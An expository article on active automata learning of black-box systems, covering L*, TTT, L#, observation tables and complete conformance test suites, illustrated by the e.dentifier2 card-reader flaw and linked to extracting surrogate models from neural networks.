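# Active automata learning of black-box software as a precedent for extracting models from neural networks

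## What it means to learn a model of a black-box program

Active automata learning is a family of methods that work out how a program behaves by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. The result is a state machine, which lists the program's possible states and gives the output and next state for each combination of state and input. The methods treat the program as a black box, requiring a way to operate it but not its source code. The theory goes back to the 1950s, and since about 1999 software engineers have used it to examine protocol implementations, bank cards and embedded controllers. Researchers have since applied the same methods to neural networks. In both settings, the main difficulty is knowing how far to trust a model based on a finite number of experiments.

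### A card reader and a Lego robot

The Dutch bank ABN-AMRO gave its Internet-banking customers the e.dentifier2, a handheld smartcard reader with a display, a keypad and a USB cable. The customer inserts a bank card, types a PIN, reads the transaction on the display and presses OK. Only then should the card produce a cryptogram, a code that proves to the bank that the customer approved. This is meant to protect the customer even when malware controls the PC, but *Designed to Fail* (Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2012) showed that it does not. Eavesdropping on the USB traffic and replaying it revealed that the device reports the OK press to the PC, which then requests the cryptogram. An attacker who controls the PC can send that request without waiting for the customer, and the device will process it. The transaction text stays on the display for less than a second. Blom and colleagues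 carried out the attack in a real banking session.

Chalupar, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Reverse Engineering using Lego®*, then tried to get the same result automatically instead of by hand. Because the device's buttons have to be pressed physically, they built a Lego robot to press them. A Raspberry Pi computer drove three motors, one each for OK, Cancel and a digit key, and the team programmed its own bank card (de Ruiter, 2019, *Black-box security analysis of state machine implementations*). Two members of the team had taken part in the manual analysis, so they knew what there was to find. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can expose a known flaw of this kind, which is weaker than evidence that it can discover an unknown one.

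Poll, de Ruiter and Schubert, in *Protocol state machines and session languages*, print the resulting models. The learning software had four inputs at its disposal, each bundling messages that occur together in a normal payment. The model of the flawed device has four states, with these outputs:

| State | Enter PIN | Display data | Press OK | Request cryptogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialised | OK | error | timeout | error |
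| PIN verified | OK | OK | timeout | cryptogram |
| Wait for confirmation | OK | error | OK | **cryptogram** |
| Unconfirmed cryptogram | OK | error | OK | error |

The entry in bold shows the vulnerability. The device returns a cryptogram while it is still waiting for the customer's confirmation. In the model of the repaired device, the same entry is an error response, and there is no fourth state.

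### The machine and its states

The device here is the *system under learning*, the general term for any program, device or network that someone is trying to model through its inputs and outputs alone. The table describes a *Mealy machine*, a finite-state machine whose output for each input depends on its current state. It has a finite set of states Q with a starting state q₀, a finite set of inputs I, a finite set of outputs O, and two functions. When input i arrives in state q, δ(q, i) gives the next state and λ(q, i) gives the output. The table shows λ but not δ. Much of the theory is written for a simpler machine, the *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), which only accepts or rejects each input sequence. A DFA for the card reader might accept exactly those sequences whose last input yields a cryptogram.

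A state in such a model stands for all the histories after which the device will behave identically, and it need not correspond to any variable in the device's software. In the repaired device, pressing OK while a transaction is on the display leads back to "PIN verified", the state the device was in before the transaction appeared. A customer would call the situations before and after the transaction different, but the model has one state for both because any sequence of the four inputs produces the same outputs in each.

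The choice of inputs and outputs, the *alphabet*, therefore determines what the model can show. When the experimenters gave the learner a larger alphabet for the same flawed device, with separate messages in place of some of the bundles, the model grew from four states to 22. Poll and colleagues reproduce the diagram only to show that it is unreadable, and they find the complexity worrying in a device that does so little. The larger model also has different outputs for empty and valid cryptograms, while the smaller one has a single output for both. Neither is the true model, because each describes the device only in terms of its own alphabet.

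### The learner and the teacher

Most learning algorithms in use follow a scheme that Dana Angluin published in 1987. She described learning as a game between a learner, who knows only the alphabet, and a teacher, who knows the machine. The learner can ask two kinds of questions.

In a *membership query*, the learner sends the system one input sequence and observes the output. For the flawed card reader, the query "enter PIN, display data, request cryptogram" gets the reply "OK, OK, cryptogram". The name comes from the DFA setting, where the learner asks whether a word belongs to the target language (Oxford lecture notes, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*). Once the learner has enough replies, it proposes a *hypothesis*, a state machine that fits them.

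In an *equivalence query*, the learner asks whether its hypothesis behaves exactly like the system on every input sequence. If it does, learning ends. If not, the teacher must supply a *counterexample*, an input sequence on which the two give different outputs. Suppose the learner is working on the flawed card reader and its hypothesis is the three-state machine of the repaired one. The teacher can reply with the sequence just quoted, since the hypothesis predicts an error at the third step. The learner can then tell that its hypothesis is missing a state, and it returns to membership queries.

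Angluin called a teacher who can answer both membership and equivalence queries *minimally adequate*. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) also examines subset, superset, disjointness and exhaustiveness queries. Membership queries alone are never enough, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of replies but differ on other inputs. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in theory, because the learner could propose every possible machine one by one in order of size, but combining the two kinds of query makes learning practical.

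Running a real program can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. For a membership query, the experimenter restarts the program, feeds in the sequence and records the output. An equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences, and each run settles only one. No person can answer it either, because someone who already had the exact state machine would have no need to learn it. In his slides, de Ruiter notes that the teacher in theory knows the state machine and decides whether a hypothesis is correct, but that in practice this check "needs to be approximated".

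The usual approximation is conformance testing, in which a tool derives a finite set of input sequences from the hypothesis and runs them on the system. Any discrepancy is a counterexample. Finding none shows only that the hypothesis and the system agree on these tests, unless the tester assumes a limit on how many states the system has. For example, a card reader that released a cryptogram after fifty presses of Cancel could pass every test the robot ran. Poll and colleagues say that their own models would not reveal a well-hidden backdoor, although in their experience the models do reveal many flaws in program logic.

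### What the method takes for granted

The survey *Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) lists three assumptions behind the scheme: a finite automaton can describe the system, the learner knows the alphabet in advance and it stays fixed, and a teacher is available. Work on real systems also assumes that the experimenter can reset the system and that the system responds the same way each time. Meeting these conditions can take considerable care, as in the case of the card reader.

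The system must be reset between membership queries so that each one starts from the same state. Otherwise, the learner may mistake the effects of earlier queries for the system's response to the current one. Restarting is enough to reset many programs, but a bank card retains some state, and three wrong PINs block it permanently. If the learner's input alphabet included "enter wrong PIN", it would soon block an ordinary card and end the experiment. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to learn without resets by using *homing sequences*, which are input sequences whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. Most practical work still resets the system after every query.

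The system must also be deterministic. The card reader's raw output is not, because the card has a transaction counter that enters into the computation of each cryptogram, so the same keystrokes produce different bytes each time. The experiment works because a *mapper*, a component that translates between the learner's few abstract symbols and the system's concrete messages, replaces all those bytes with the one symbol "cryptogram". Slow responses cause a similar problem, since a system will appear nondeterministic to the learner if a reply arrives just before the time limit in one run and just after it in the next.

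The same translation helps meet the requirement that the system have finitely many states. The card's counter alone gives it an enormous number of states, but these differences don't appear in the outputs the learner sees, so a handful of states is enough for the chosen alphabet. The assumption that needs checking is therefore that finitely many states can describe the behaviour at the chosen level of abstraction, and whoever chooses that level usually has to know a fair amount about the system already.

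### Learning from experiments and learning from logs

Another way to get a state machine from a program is *passive learning*, which fits a machine to records of the program's past runs. *Learning Meets Verification* calls this the offline approach and associates it with Biermann, in contrast to Angluin's online approach. Passive learning doesn't require anyone to interact with the system, but Ali and colleagues point out that behaviour missing from the records will be missing or wrong in the model.

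This is a serious drawback for security work. The bank's own software always waited for the customer to press OK before it requested a cryptogram, so years of logs from honest customers would not have shown the flaw. Poll and colleagues describe a plainer case, a client for the SSH remote-login protocol whose programmers had forgotten to check the order of messages. The client could ask for a username and password before any encryption key was in place. It worked perfectly with any server that followed the standard, so ordinary use would never have revealed the problem. An active learner routinely sends messages in the wrong order, because it has to find out what every input does in every state. Blom and colleagues had already argued in 2012 that the card reader had few enough message types and states to try each message in each state, and that doing so would inevitably have exposed the flaw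 before the device went on the market.

### From Moore to the telephone network

Edward Moore first posed the problem of identifying a finite automaton from experiments in 1956. He gave an exponential algorithm and proved that the exponential growth is inherent in the problem. Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, needs a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of states of the smallest correct machine and the length of the counterexamples. It can do this because a teacher supplies the counterexamples, which Moore's experimenter would have had to search for. Without a teacher, the learner has to search for them by testing its hypothesis.

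For about a decade, L* was studied mainly in learning theory. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis applied it to software in *Black Box Checking*, which addressed how to test whether an implementation of unknown structure satisfies given properties. Engineers could already check properties of a known design, or test an unknown implementation against a design. To check properties of an unknown implementation, they needed a model of it, and the paper proposed learning one with Angluin's algorithm. Running the implementation supplies the answers to membership queries, and conformance testing replaces the equivalence queries.

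Around the same time, Bernhard Steffen's group in Dortmund was applying automata learning to telecommunication systems at Siemens. The group used learned models for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a system still does what the old one did. This suited the setting, because the systems were large and up-to-date specifications were scarce. The group also built LearnLib, the software library later used in the card-reader experiments. The literature from these years uses several names for much the same activity, including regular inference, regular extrapolation, grammatical inference and, among security researchers, protocol state fuzzing.

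### The same problem with a neural network

A *surrogate* is a simpler model extracted from a neural network and analyzed in its place. For example, an analyst might extract a DFA from a network that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and then accepts or rejects it. The analyst is in much the same position as the owners of the Lego robot. Running the network on a chosen sequence answers a membership query, far faster than a motor can press a button. But the analyst still cannot answer an equivalence query directly, even with every weight of the network on disk, because the weights are not a state machine that can be compared with the hypothesis. The analyst also has to make the same working assumptions, and the assumption of finitely many states is harder to defend for a network whose internal state is a list of real numbers than for a device with a four-step protocol.

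A surrogate's quality is usually measured by its *fidelity*, how often it gives the same output as the network it came from. Fidelity depends on the inputs used to compute it, as the two card readers show. Suppose an analyst used the three-state model of the repaired device as a surrogate for the flawed one. Its fidelity would be 100 per cent on honest customers' sessions. Four inputs give 64 possible sequences of length three, and the model predicts the flawed device's outputs correctly on 63 of them, a fidelity of just over 98 per cent. The remaining sequence is "enter PIN, display data, request cryptogram", the attack that Blom and colleagues carried out.

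## How a learner builds a state machine from queries

A learner observes only a system's inputs and outputs, not its states. To build a state machine, it has to work out which input sequences leave the system in the same state. It tests this by following each sequence with the same further inputs. If these produce different outputs after two sequences, the two sequences lead to different states.

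### When two histories lead to the same state

*Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) uses a coffee machine as an example. Filling the water tank and inserting a coffee pod leads to the same state in either order. Filling only the tank leads to a different state, because pressing the button then breaks the machine instead of producing coffee.

For a Mealy machine, two input sequences u and v are equivalent if every continuation w produces the same outputs after u as after v. For DFAs, this is the relation in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. As stated in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025), the theorem is that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when the relation sorts all input sequences into finitely many classes. These classes are then the states of the smallest such automaton, so a learner that finds the classes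 has found the machine.

A learner can't try every continuation, so it keeps a finite set of them as tests and provisionally treats two histories as equivalent if no test separates them. A difference in output proves that the two histories lead to different states, while agreement only means that the learner hasn't yet found a continuation that separates them.

### The observation table

An example machine has two inputs, a and b. It outputs 1 on every third consecutive a and 0 otherwise, and b returns it to the start. Its three states correspond to having counted zero, one or two a's. The learner knows only that the inputs are a and b.

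L*, the algorithm from Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), keeps its results in an *observation table*. Each row is labeled with a prefix, the input sequence the learner sends first, and each column with a suffix, the input sequence that follows. The entry is the system's output during the suffix. For the DFA version, the lecture notes *Learning a DFA* define the entry as 1 if the system accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that stand for states. The lower part holds every one-input extension of those prefixes, which the learner needs to find out where the transitions lead.

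At the start, the upper part contains only the empty sequence, written ε, and the columns are the single inputs:

| Part | Prefix | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 0 | 0 |
| lower | a | 0 | 0 |
| lower | b | 0 | 0 |

The learner fills in each table entry with one membership query. For the entry in row a and column a, it resets the machine, sends aa and writes down the second output.

The learner then checks whether the table is *closed*, meaning that every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. A lower row without a match stands for a state the learner has not listed yet, so the learner moves it to the upper part and adds rows for its extensions. Here all three rows are identical, so the table is closed.

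The learner turns a closed table into a hypothesis by making each distinct upper row a state. To find where input i leads from the state with prefix s, it finds the upper row that matches the row for s followed by i. The output on that transition is the entry in row s, column i. The table above gives a one-state machine that always outputs 0. This hypothesis is wrong, but it agrees with all six queries.

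### From one state to three

The learner submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query, and the teacher replies with the counterexample aaa. The system outputs 0, 0, 1, while the hypothesis predicts 0, 0, 0. This shows that the hypothesis is wrong, but the learner still has to locate the mistake.

Rivest and Schapire found an efficient way to locate the wrong transition using a counterexample. The learner cuts the counterexample into a beginning and a remainder. It looks up which state the hypothesis reaches after the beginning, takes the prefix that stands for this state in the table, and runs that prefix followed by the remainder on the real system. If the beginning is empty, the learner runs the original counterexample, and the system's output differs from what the hypothesis predicts. If the beginning is the whole counterexample, no remainder is left to test and the two agree. Somewhere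 between these cuts, moving the cut by one input makes the disagreement disappear, and the hypothesis's transition on that input leads to the wrong state.

In the example, the contradiction disappears at the first step. With the cut before the first a, the learner runs aaa, and the last output is 1. With the cut after the first a, the hypothesis is in its only state, whose prefix is ε, so the learner runs only the remaining aa and gets 0, 0, as predicted. The system must therefore be in a different state after a than at the start, and the suffix aa distinguishes the two states.

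The learner adds aa as a column and records both outputs for it. Row ε now has the entry 00 and row a the entry 01, so the table is no longer closed. Prefix a moves to the upper part, which brings in the new rows aa and ab. Row aa has the entry 10, which also matches nothing in the upper part, so it moves up too. After the learner has added rows for aaa and aab, the table is closed again:

| Part | Prefix | a | b | aa |
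|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| upper | a | 0 | 0 | 01 |
| upper | aa | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| lower | b | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| lower | ab | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| lower | aaa | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| lower | aab | 0 | 0 | 00 |

The new hypothesis has three states. Input a leads from ε to a, from a to aa, and from aa back to ε, because row aaa matches row ε. Input b leads to ε from every state. The transition from aa on input a outputs 1, as given by the table entry for that prefix and input. The next equivalence query confirms that this machine is correct. One counterexample was enough to reveal two missing states because the suffix aa happens to produce a different output from each of the three states.

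### What the original algorithm does with the counterexample

Angluin's own version of L* adds every prefix of the counterexample to the upper part of the table, in this case a, aa and aaa, instead of looking for the faulty transition. Rows ε and a are still identical, with the entries 0 and 0, but extending both prefixes by a gives rows a and aa, which differ in column a. Two histories that lead to the same state must also lead to the same state after the same input, so the table is not *consistent*. To repair it, the learner adds a column for a new suffix, made by putting the extending input in front of the suffix that showed the difference. The new suffix is aa, the same one that Rivest and Schapire's method finds.

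Here the original version needs only slightly more rows in the final table, nine instead of seven. The extra rows come from prefixes that stand for states already in the table. The slides *Learning with queries* use the example of a DFA that accepts sequences with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Their final table has six upper rows for four states, and for each redundant row the learner must also add the row's extensions and fill in all the entries.

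The waste grows with the length of the counterexample. A counterexample of 1,000 inputs could add as many as 1,000 prefixes to the original table. Rivest and Schapire's method can find the faulty transition by binary search, which takes about ten queries, and then adds one column. It also makes the consistency check unnecessary, because no two rows in the upper part of the table are ever the same.

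### Discrimination trees and long counterexamples

Even a table without superfluous rows contains entries the learner doesn't need. In the final table above, column aa alone tells the three states apart, but the learner has also filled in columns a and b for every row. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a *discrimination tree*, in which each inner node holds a suffix, each branch corresponds to an output, and each leaf represents a state. To find where a transition leads, the learner runs the prefix that ends with that transition, followed by the suffix at the root. It takes the branch for the observed output and repeats this at the next node until it reaches a leaf. For the example machine, the tree needs only the suffix aa, with branches 00, 01 and 10, so the learner can place each transition with one query.

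The suffixes in the tree come from counterexamples, which causes trouble when the counterexamples are long. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) focuses on counterexamples from monitoring, where software watches a system in daily use and reports any behaviour that the model doesn't predict. Its example is a file that a user can open, read and close. The user can also write to the file, but only after changing its access mode with the command "chmod rw" while it is closed. This command has no immediately visible effect, so a learner can easily miss the new state it leads to. The missing state shows only when someone changes the mode, opens the file and writes to it.

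In their example, the trace that reveals the mistake has 15 operations. The file is opened, read and closed twice before the mode change and twice after it, then opened again and written to. The mode change, one opening and the write would have been enough. Rivest and Schapire's method discards much of what comes before the mode change but keeps everything after it as a suffix. From then on, the learner has to replay the useless reading and closing whenever it uses that suffix to place a transition. Algorithms that store the prefix have the same problem with the operations before the mode change.

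TTT removes the useless operations from both parts. It uses the long suffix to split a state but marks it as temporary, then looks for a replacement made of a single input followed by a suffix that is already permanent. Isberner and colleagues demonstrate this on a DFA that accepts a sequence if the number of a's in it is 3, 7, 11 and so on, regardless of the b's. The learner first obtains the suffix aabbb from the counterexample bbbaaabbb. The resulting two-state hypothesis contradicts an answer already stored in the tree, which gives the learner another counterexample without an equivalence query and leads it to all four states. TTT then replaces the long suffixes one at a time until the tree contains only ε, a and aa, which is the same tree it would have built from the shortest counterexample, aaa.

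### Building the machine from differences

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that stores every run in an *observation tree* rather than a table or discrimination tree. The root represents the initial state, each branch represents an input and is labelled with the output, and runs that begin with the same inputs share their first branches. Two nodes are *apart* if the learner has tried the same input sequence from both and seen different outputs. Nodes that are apart must correspond to different states of the real system.

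L# keeps a *basis*, a set of nodes that are all apart from one another, and a *frontier*, the nodes one input beyond the basis. It works by four rules:

1. If a frontier node is apart from every node in the basis, it represents a new state and joins the basis.
2. If an input has not been tried from a basis node, the learner tries it.
3. If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, the learner runs from it a sequence that separates those two. Whatever the result, the node will be apart from at least one of them.
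4. If no frontier node is apart from the whole basis and every input has been tried from every basis node, the learner can match each frontier node with a basis node and propose a hypothesis.

On the example machine, L# first tries a and b from the root, sees two zeros and proposes the same one-state hypothesis as L*. The counterexample aaa then adds a path with the outputs 0, 0, 1. The inputs aa give 00 from the root and 01 from the node after a, so these two nodes are apart. The node after aa is apart from both, because a gives 1 there and 0 at the other two. All three nodes join the basis, so the learner has found every state without asking another membership query. Four transitions remain, and the learner can find where they lead with the runs baa, abaa, aabaa and aaaaa. The last two outputs of each run are 00, so all four transitions lead back to the start state.

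An *adaptive distinguishing sequence* can shorten such tests by choosing each input according to the outputs so far. To identify a state of the example machine, the tester sends a. If the output is 1, the machine had counted two a's. Otherwise the tester sends a second a, and the output shows whether the machine had counted one or none. This takes one run, whereas separate tests for each pair of states would each need a reset.

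Frohme built his ADT algorithm around these sequences because resetting can take longer than anything else in an experiment. Developers often run software for embedded devices in a simulator, for example, and may have to restart the whole simulator before each query. Longer queries are then worthwhile if they reduce the number of resets. Some machines have no adaptive sequence that separates all their states, so a learner can't rely on such sequences alone. Vaandrager and colleagues compute their adaptive sequences from the observation tree, choosing the inputs they expect to separate the most states.

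### How many queries learning takes

Here n is the number of states in the target machine (not the hypothesis), p is the number of inputs, and m is the length of the longest counterexample. TTT needs O(n) equivalence queries and O(pn² + n log m) membership queries, where O means "at most proportional to" for large values. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so there can be at most n − 1 counterexamples, and binary search analyses each in about log m queries. The machine has pn transitions, and placing each one takes at most n − 1 queries, because each query rules out at least one state. The original L* can need about pmn² membership queries, since every counterexample may add m rows. L# has the same bounds as TTT, and Rivest and Schapire's algorithm has the same bound on membership queries.

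In practice, learners usually need fewer queries than these bounds allow. Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on models of SSH, TCP and TLS implementations and of bank cards, the largest of which had 66 states and 13 inputs. L# needed between pn and 4pn membership queries, or one to four for each transition. For a machine of the largest size, that is 858 to 3,432 queries, whereas pn² is 56,628.

The number of queries doesn't fully measure the work of learning, because a long query takes more time than a short one. Vaandrager and colleagues therefore also counted every input and reset sent to the system, repeating each experiment 100 times. Rivest and Schapire's version of L* used the most inputs and resets during learning. Basic L# did no better than TTT or ADT, but L# with adaptive sequences was among the algorithms that used the fewest on every model. When the count also included the tests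 that stood in for equivalence queries, all the algorithms had similar totals. Testing made up most of each total, so a better learner can reduce it only modestly. Memory was another limit, as the prototype failed on an industrial controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, whose observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

Fica and Otop point out that the room for better algorithms is limited, because the number of different machines grows exponentially with the number of states and the learner needs enough answers to single out one of them. They propose giving the learner some information in advance, as rules for rewriting input sequences. One of their examples fits the machine above. If the learner is told that b always returns the machine to the start, it can delete everything before the last b in a query. The final L* table has 21 entries, which take 18 different input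 sequences. Running a long sequence also shows the outputs for its beginnings, so eight runs would cover them all. With the rule about b, the two runs baa and aaaaa are enough.

The saving depends on the rule being true, and Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the target. A tester looking for bugs who tells the learner that Cancel always resets a device will not discover a situation where it doesn't. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) adds prior knowledge to the observation tree, using a reference that marks certain input sequences as leading to errors. The learner can then tell two nodes apart after trying an input sequence from only one of them, if the system responds normally there and the reference predicts an error from the other.

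### LearnLib and AALpy

In their paper *LearnLib* (2025), Frohme, Howar and Steffen describe the current state of the Java library from Dortmund that the card-reader team used. It consists of interchangeable parts. The user supplies the alphabet and a way to operate the system, and chooses the rest from the library:

- A *learner* builds the hypotheses. The options include L*, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, TTT, ADT and L#.
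- A *membership oracle* runs input sequences on the system and returns the outputs. It can divide the work among several copies of the system.
- A *cache* stores answers, so that a repeated query does not reach the system.
- An *equivalence oracle* looks for counterexamples. It may use a list of prepared sequences, random inputs or systematic conformance tests.

In the paper's example, the program starts two copies of an application, divides queries between them and puts a cache in front of both. It then chains two equivalence oracles. The first replays critical runs that the developers have specified, and the second generates systematic tests only when those runs reveal no more differences. The learner, which uses TTT internally, proposes a hypothesis. Whenever the oracles find a counterexample, the program passes it to the learner, which refines the hypothesis. The loop stops when the oracles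 find no more counterexamples.

The learner and the equivalence oracle exchange only hypotheses and counterexamples, so either can be replaced without changing the other. A researcher can compare two learners under the same tests. The example also uses the same learner after the application is in service, with a monitor supplying the counterexamples. The counterexamples may cover days of operation, so Frohme and colleagues choose TTT.

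Most of LearnLib's former competitors, including libalf and Tomte, have had no release for years. Besides LearnLib, AALpy is the only library that Frohme and colleagues know to be in active development. It is written in Python, which makes it convenient for work on neural networks, and it can learn nondeterministic and stochastic models as well as deterministic ones. Frohme and colleagues consider speed comparisons between such tools inconclusive because the results often depend on the use case. For most users, the choice will depend more on the programming language and the type of model they need than on speed.

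### Observed states and unobserved ones

In the finished table for the example machine, the three upper rows have the entries 00, 01 and 10 in column aa. These entries record what the real system did, so if the system is deterministic and the reset works, any correct model must have at least three states, whatever further queries show. The number of states in a hypothesis is therefore a lower limit on the number in the system, at the chosen level of abstraction.

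The transitions back to known states have weaker support. The learner sends the transition after aaa back to the start because the suffixes a, b and aa produced the same outputs after aaa as they did from the start. Suppose the real machine outputs 1 on the third consecutive a but not on the sixth, and restarts its count only after the sixth. This six-state machine gives the same outputs as the three-state machine on all 18 sequences in the table, since none of them contains more than five a's in a row, so the learner would propose the same hypothesis. All three states in that hypothesis would be real, but the transition after aaa should lead to a fourth state, and the shortest sequence that reveals this is aaaaaa.

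Vaandrager and colleagues prove that a hypothesis is correct if every input has been tried from every basis node, every frontier node is apart from all basis nodes except one, and the basis has as many nodes as the system has distinguishable states. The learner can check the first two conditions in its own records, but to check the third, it would have to know how many distinguishable states the system has.

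## Equivalence queries and conformance tests with a completeness guarantee

An equivalence query is easy to answer when both machines are known explicitly. A program runs them together on the same inputs and records the pairs of states they reach. There are finitely many pairs, so the program eventually finds a difference in output or runs out of new pairs. Aarts, Kuppens and colleagues, in *Improving Active Mealy Machine Learning for Protocol Conformance Testing*, used this check to learn faulty variants of a communication protocol. They had a model of the reference version, so they could compare each hypothesis with that model, then run any input sequence that separated the two on the variant itself.

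Usually there is no such model, so the tester can only run input sequences and check the outputs. The tester's assumptions about the system determine what these runs prove.

### Why testing needs an assumption

For every hypothesis and every finite set of tests, some machine passes all the tests but still differs from the hypothesis. *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024) explains why. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave like the hypothesis for the first N inputs and differently after that.

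Such a system needs at most n(N + 1) states, because it only has to track the state the hypothesis would be in and count the inputs since the last reset. For a three-state hypothesis and tests of up to 100 inputs, 303 states are enough, however many tests the tester runs.

A tester who wants a guarantee therefore has to rule out some machines in advance. The machines that remain form the *fault domain*. A test suite T for a hypothesis H is *complete* for a fault domain U if every machine in U whose outputs differ from H's on some input sequence also differs from H on at least one sequence in T, and so fails a test.

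A complete test suite can still be worthless. If U contains only the hypothesis H, the empty suite is complete, because U contains no faulty machine to detect. Passing a complete suite proves H correct only if the real system belongs to U, which the tests can't establish.

The most common fault domain contains all machines with at most n + k states, where n is the number of states in the hypothesis. A suite that is complete for this domain is called *k-complete*. Many papers use m for the total n + k and call the suite *m-complete* instead.

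A k-complete suite always exists. If a machine with n states and a machine with n + k states behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n + k − 1 inputs, so a tester could run every sequence of that length. But for a hypothesis with ten states, ten inputs and k = 1, that suite would contain 10²⁰ sequences.

### The three parts of the W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found a much smaller complete suite, now known as the *W-method*. Each test consists of three parts, and the suite contains every combination of them:

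- The first part covers the transitions of the hypothesis. The tester chooses one input sequence for reaching each state, starting with the empty sequence for the initial state, and adds every extension of these sequences by one input.
- The middle part can be any sequence of up to k inputs. It is there to reach states that the system has and the hypothesis lacks.
- The last part is a suffix from a set W. Any two states of the hypothesis give different outputs on at least one suffix in this set.

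Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the suite as P · I^(≤k+1) · W, where P contains only the sequences that reach the states and I^(≤k+1) contains all sequences of at most k + 1 inputs. This gives the same tests, but counts the input that crosses the transition as part of the middle term, I^(≤k+1).

In the three-state hypothesis for the machine that outputs 1 on every third consecutive a, the sequences ε, a and aa reach the three states, and the suffix aa separates them. With k = 0, only the tests baa, abaa, aabaa and aaaaa need to be run, because all the others in the suite are prefixes of these.

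To prove that the W-method is k-complete, suppose the system has at most n + k states and passes every test. After the n sequences in P, the suffixes produce n different sets of outputs, so these sequences lead to n different states, and at most k others are left. The tester can look for those one input away from the known states, then two inputs away, and so on. Each increase in distance must reach at least one new state until none remain, so k inputs from the known states are enough to reach them all.

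The second step concerns the transitions. From every state of the system, the tester has tried every input, compared the output with the hypothesis's, and used the suffixes to check which state the input led to. If everything agrees, each state of the system corresponds to exactly one state of the hypothesis. On each input, corresponding states give the same output and lead to corresponding states, so no input sequence can distinguish the two machines.

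### What each extra state costs

The number of tests follows from the three parts. The n sequences in P have pn extensions by one input. If P contains no unnecessary sequences, n − 1 of these extensions are already in P, which leaves pn − n + 1. There are pᵏ middle sequences of length k. With w suffixes, the number of full-length tests is

(pn − n + 1) · pᵏ · w.

Tests with shorter middle sequences are often beginnings of longer tests, and the rest don't change the order of growth. For large p the total is close to n · w · pᵏ⁺¹. Separating n states takes at most n − 1 suffixes, so for a fixed k the suite grows polynomially with the size of the hypothesis. In the case where brute force required 10²⁰ sequences, the formula gives at most 8,190. But each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of tests by p.

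| Hypothesis | States | Inputs | Tests, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-a machine, first hypothesis | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Three-a machine, final hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| Coffee machine | 2 | 4 | 7 | 28 | 112 | 7,168 |
| Lock that never opens | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first row is the one-state hypothesis that always outputs 0. It has no states to tell apart, so the tests need no suffix and consist of all sequences of k + 1 inputs. With k = 1 these are aa, ab, ba and bb. The system outputs only zeros on all four, so the wrong hypothesis passes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system has three states and k = 1 allows for only two. With k = 2 there are eight tests, and on one of them, aaa, the system outputs a 1 where the hypothesis outputs 0.

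The last row concerns a lock with ten keys and a six-digit code. The lock counts how many digits of the code it has received in the right order, goes back to zero after a mistake and opens on the sixth correct digit. It therefore has six states. Until the learner happens to enter the code, it sees the same output every time and proposes a one-state machine that never opens. To allow for the five missing states, the tester needs k = 5 and a million tests, exactly one of which opens the lock. At one test per second, this takes more than eleven days. With k = 4, the tester would run 100,000 tests, none of which would open the lock.

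Choosing the tests more cleverly would not help much. Each of the million possible codes gives a different six-state lock, and all of these locks are in the fault domain. A run reveals a particular lock only if it contains that lock's code, and each key press completes at most one new six-digit sequence, so any complete suite needs at least a million key presses. Moore used combination locks as an example in 1956.

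A learner may find the early counterexamples long before the end of a test suite. No test fails for the final, correct hypothesis, so the tester has to run the whole suite at least once to obtain the guarantee.

### Fewer suffixes for the same guarantee

Several later methods give the same guarantee with fewer or shorter tests, mostly by leaving out unneeded suffixes. The W-method runs every suffix after every sequence, including suffixes that separate states irrelevant to the test. In the three-a machine, for example, the suffix a is enough to identify the state reached after two a's, and only the other two states need the longer suffix aa.

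The *Wp-method* gives each state its own set of suffixes, which separates that state from all the others. The tester still runs the full set W after each sequence in P followed by up to k further inputs, to establish which states the system has. After one more input, the tester runs only the suffixes for the state the hypothesis predicts.

The *HSI-method* uses these smaller sets throughout, but requires the sets for any two states to share a suffix that separates those states. Otherwise, the tester might examine the same state of the system twice, with different suffixes, and mistake it for two different states. Methods that use adaptive distinguishing sequences are special cases of the HSI-method and can reduce the suffixes to a single experiment.

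The H-, SPY- and SPYH-methods save more by choosing suffixes case by case. For instance, when two sequences must lead to the same state in both the system and the hypothesis, the SPY-method needs to test a suffix after only one of them. None of these methods removes the factor pᵏ, and the lock example shows that no k-complete method can.

### The objection that nobody knows k

The guarantee depends on an upper limit on the number of states, which a tester who sees only inputs and outputs has no good way to set. Vaandrager and colleagues point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If a ten-state model of a device leaves out one such variable, the device may have 20 states, so the tester needs k = 10. With ten inputs, the formula gives 910 billion tests for each suffix. Testing is feasible with k = 1 or 2, but a single omitted variable may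 then put the system outside the fault domain.

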